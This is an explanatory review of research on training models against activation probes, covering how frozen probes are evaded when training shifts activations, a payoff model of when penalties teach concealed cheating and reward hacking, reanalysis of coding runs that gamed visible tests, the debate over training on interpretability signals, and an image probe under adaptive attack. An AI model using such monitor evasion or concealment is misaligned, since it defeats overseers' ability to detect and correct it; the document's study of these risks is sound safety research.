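A monitor that catches ordinary misuse can still fail under optimization pressure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that, in published tests, adversaries who could optimize against a known activation monitor have defeated it. These results apply to white-box attackers, but not to most people who misuse a hosted model, since they can only write prompts. Red-teaming of deployed monitors is better evidence about prompt-only misuse.

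Training can put more pressure on a monitor than a prompt can, because it changes the model itself. If a developer adds a probe's score to the training loss, training can lower the loss by making the model behave better or by changing how the model represents the same bad behavior so that the probe misses it.

### Training a model against its own probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an experiment in which probes were the only source of safety training. The experiment started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that stopped refusing after direction removal. A separate experiment on honesty used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers.

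They first fitted a probe to one layer's activations on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. In each of 50 training steps, the model then answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, the probe scored every token of the answers, and the researchers adjusted the model to lower

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

z is the probe's score, which is positive if a token looks harmful. A token with a score of 2 contributes 3, a token at −0.5 contributes 0.5, and a token at −1 or below contributes nothing. The drift term is the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on ordinary instructions, so it discourages changes to the model's other behavior. The constant β was 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral.

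The researchers also tried a detector made of 16 non-linear probes, which raises an alarm if any probe does. These probes score ReLU(Eh + e) instead of the activation h, where E and e are weights and ReLU sets negative entries to zero.

The researchers treated the probes in three ways. A frozen probe stayed the same throughout. An updated probe kept learning after each step from the original labeled answers and the changed model's activations on them. In the third version, they discarded the probe after each step and fitted a new one from scratch.

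A language model judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. For each run, the researchers picked the step with the lowest score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's average result on three general benchmarks. They then tested it on 40 new harmful requests:

| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
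| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One linear probe, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear probes, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| DPO on 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss reached zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the 100 requests the researchers tracked during training. Refitting the probes mattered much more than the type of probe.

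### Why the frozen probes failed

Training shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the frozen probe's boundary. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The probe almost stops raising alarms, but the gap between the groups is still 4, and the probe ranks harmful answers above harmless ones as well as before. In Llama, harmful answers crossed the boundary within the first five training steps but remained separate from the harmless ones.

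The loss seems to encourage this shortcut. It penalizes high scores on answers to both kinds of request but doesn't reward keeping the two groups apart, so shifting everything in one direction is enough to lower it.

A monitor that reads a fixed place in the model's activations is therefore fragile even when the concept stays readable. AUROC doesn't reveal this failure because it ignores the threshold. Providers may also have this problem without training against a probe, since Nakamura found that ordinary post-training shifts activations on harmful and harmless requests together. After each change to a model, a provider could run the old probe on a fixed set of labeled examples. If the average scores for the harmful and harmless examples have moved by the same amount, a new threshold is enough, but if the gap between them has shrunk, the probe needs refitting.

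In the runs with refitted probes, the probe's final direction was up to 90 degrees from its original one. A new threshold alone would probably not have made the original probe work again in those models.

### How the models behaved afterwards

The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often reinterpreted the request, and one answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained only placeholders. A large share, especially from Mistral, was garbled. The models therefore scored low on harmfulness partly because their output broke down when they approached harmful content. The researchers call this a limit of the method, since a probe penalizes bad answers without specifying what a good one would be. The damage on harmless requests was small,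 with refusals at or below 6%.

The improvement held under two standard types of attack, with harmfulness staying at or below 0.14. The researchers stress that these attacks were not adaptive, and they do not claim that the models are secure.

They also tested removing refusal directions, which changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct. The probe-trained models may have the same resistance that fail-closed alignment produced, or the procedure may have had little to find, since it searches for directions that control refusal and these models almost never refuse. Some other single direction might still control how they handle harmful requests. The scores are also noisy. For one Llama model, the paper gives harmfulness before removal as 0.22 in one table and 0.35 in another, on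 the same 40 requests.

Models trained with new probes at each step were less resistant. In three of four cases, removal raised their harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22.

Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations almost completely undid the safety of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes, raising its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning barely changed the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that their method changes the weights only slightly, so later training easily overrides it. This may be the most serious limitation for providers that let customers fine-tune their models.

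The honesty experiment had better side effects, and the model's answers stayed coherent. The experiment used MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Before training, Qwen3-14B stayed honest on 47% of 100 questions. Training with updated probes raised this to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with several linear ones. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained one objected that the animal was real.

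Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose whichever of up to 30 training steps scored best on the same 100 questions. They avoided this problem in the harmfulness experiment by testing on new requests.

### Whether a fresh probe can still read the model

The paper's most important result for monitoring is that new linear probes, fitted after training had ended, detected harmful and dishonest answers about as well as they did in the starting models. For harmful answers, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 in the models trained with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. New probes worked about as well on the models trained with frozen probes, so updating the probes during training improved behavior without making harm easier or harder to detect.

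The largest drop among the updated runs was in Mistral, from 0.88 to 0.85. With 250 test answers of each kind, that could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the simple bell-curve model predicts that detection would fall from about 25% to 19% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which a provider would notice.

These tests show that the trained models still represent harm when they process harmful text from a dataset. They don't show that a probe would catch the harmful answers the trained models still write, which are the answers most likely to have gone undetected by a probe during training. The fresh probe may also respond partly to vocabulary, since in one example it gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe.

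The result for dishonesty is also narrow, because the 0.99 comes from models instructed to deceive. On the MASK questions, a fresh probe reached only 0.73 in the original Qwen model and about 0.70 after training, so dishonesty was hard to detect there even before training.

An earlier and smaller experiment points the same way. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B to write less toxic replies, using DPO on pairs of its own answers. In one version a text classifier chose the better answer in each pair, and in two others a probe or a group of ten probes did:

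| Judge of the answers | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

The starting model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest for probes to detect after training that involved no probe at all. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe detects. They ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. If the effect is real, a probe kept out of training may still stop working, because training on text can also disturb the features it detects.

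### When a penalty favors concealment

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple model to work out when a penalty teaches a system to hide its misbehavior instead of stopping. An agent receives tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. It can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat in a way that the monitor detects less often. A solved task earns a reward of 1, which the agent loses if the monitor catches it cheating.

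Suppose honest effort costs 0.3, cheating costs 0.05, and concealing it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 50% of concealed cheating:

| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 |
| Open cheating | 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.40 |

The penalty works on tasks the agent knows it can solve, because honest work earns the highest reward there. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating earns the highest reward, and the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it to remove that incentive. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible will conceal its cheating if it puts the chance that the task is impossible above 43%, because the expected reward for honest work is then below 0.40.

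In general, concealment beats open cheating if

detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for concealed cheating > cost of concealment

Hochberg's model is about cheating on tasks, but it also helps explain the results with frozen probes. The language model could shift its activations with little penalty, and doing so reduced the detection rate to almost nothing. Evasion was therefore a better option than changing its behavior. Refitting the probe after each step kept the detection rate high, so shifting the activations no longer worked.

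Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or is hiding it. If concealed cheating occurs in 10% of episodes, and the training monitor catches 50% of it while the independent one catches 80%, their alarm rates differ by 3 percentage points. If the cheating has stopped, the difference should be zero. The test assumes that the two monitors have the same error rates on everything else, and that whatever evades one doesn't also evade the other.

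Hochberg also reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which coding models faced a penalty from a deception probe. The probe gave low scores to 119 of the final models, but 75 of these scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the tests they could see than on the full set. Hochberg then ran the same probe on the original, untrained model as it read the final models' text, and this flagged 52 of the 119. Of the 67 models that passed both checks, 33 still had the large gap, so low probe scores can't replace behavioral tests.

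The same data also contain evidence in favor of penalties. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and in 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty. A penalty can reduce total misbehavior even if it leaves some hidden.

### The dispute over training on model internals

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train on interpretability signals, which are readings of a model's internal workings. He calls the practice "the most forbidden technique", a name others have adopted. The strongest argument for a ban is that developers already train on what models write, so internal readings are among the few checks that training hasn't affected. If a developer trains on those too, a reading that shows no problem could mean that the model is safe or that it has learned to look safe.

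The frozen-probe result is a clear example of this danger, and the success of updated probes doesn't remove it. Each refit blocks one way of evading the probe and pushes the model to find another, perhaps until no simple probe can read the concept. Fifty steps on a small model are weak evidence about the long training runs of the largest developers. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step, harm did become harder to read in some later layers. A company might also adopt the technique because it appears to fix a commercial problem, before checking how it affects the company's monitors.

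Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, considers the straightforward use of such training on language models almost definitely a very bad idea, but proposes an exception based on the human brain. Unlike language models, a system could store its beliefs and desires separately and update them in different ways. A monitor would read the beliefs, but its verdict would train only the desires, so training would not directly distort what the monitor reads. Byrnes concedes that if such a system found a deceptive plan that the monitor missed, the reward would still reinforce it.

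One reason to study the technique is that all training uses an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Some important goals are hard to judge from text alone, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it recognized a test. Activations might reveal the difference. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe that can be fooled may still be useful if fooling it is harder than behaving well. Even if training makes one probe unreliable, other methods of reading the model may still work. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that editing a model's goals directly is so difficult that changing its internals will probably require training.

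*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in February 2026 for more experiments on the technique's benefits and risks. The evidence so far favors this position over a ban on research. It doesn't justify using the technique in a product without an independent check, and the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. A developer can train against one monitor and keep another out of both training and the choice of which version to release, as Hochberg recommends. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is more cautious and leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because a penalty might teach the model to hide its misalignment.

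### An image probe under adaptive attack

A probe for image generation lost accuracy under adaptive attack but did not collapse. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At any step, the system can estimate the finished picture from the current one:

estimate = (current picture − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

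Here a increases toward 1 as the noise disappears. If a is 0.64, one entry of the current picture is 1.0, and the predicted noise for that entry is 0.5, then the estimate for the entry is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875.

The probe is a small network that scores this estimate for violence, nudity and other unsafe content. In the version with 50 steps, it does so every five steps. A second network then decides how strongly to steer the picture away from unsafe content. Han and Lee tested the probe against three attacks:

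| Target of the attack | AUROC | Unsafe cases missed | Unsafe final pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | Not given |
| The picture | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| The picture and the probe | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| The whole system, including the steering | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

Han and Lee call the probe robust, which overstates the result, since its miss rate quadrupled. The probe still caught most unsafe cases, even when the attack took the whole system into account.

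The probe also stayed accurate when it was used as a training signal. Han and Lee trained the steering network partly on the probe's score and never updated the probe, yet its AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. A detector that was not used in training confirmed that the pictures had become safer. In the language model experiment, by contrast, frozen probes failed within a few steps.

One likely reason is that the image model was frozen. Training could only change the steering network, which chooses a single number between 0 and 1 at each reading, so it could not shift all the activations past the probe's boundary the way it did in Llama. This is close to the separation that Byrnes describes, because the probe's output was used to train the steering network, while the probe read the image model's activations.

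The probe also reads an estimate that is close to the finished picture, so an attacker can't easily remove unsafe content from the estimate and still get an unsafe picture. A language model's activations need not resemble its answer, but a probe that keeps reading them while the model writes, like Anthropic's, may get some of the same benefit.

The tests may also have been too easy. All three attacks belonged to one family and could make only small changes to the picture. Han and Lee trained the probe to copy two existing image-safety tools and counted its errors against their verdicts, so an unsafe picture that the tools also labeled safe would not count as a miss.

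The image study differs from the language experiments in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters most. Researchers could test the first reason by freezing a language model, training only a small steering network against a frozen probe, and checking whether the probe still detects harmful answers.
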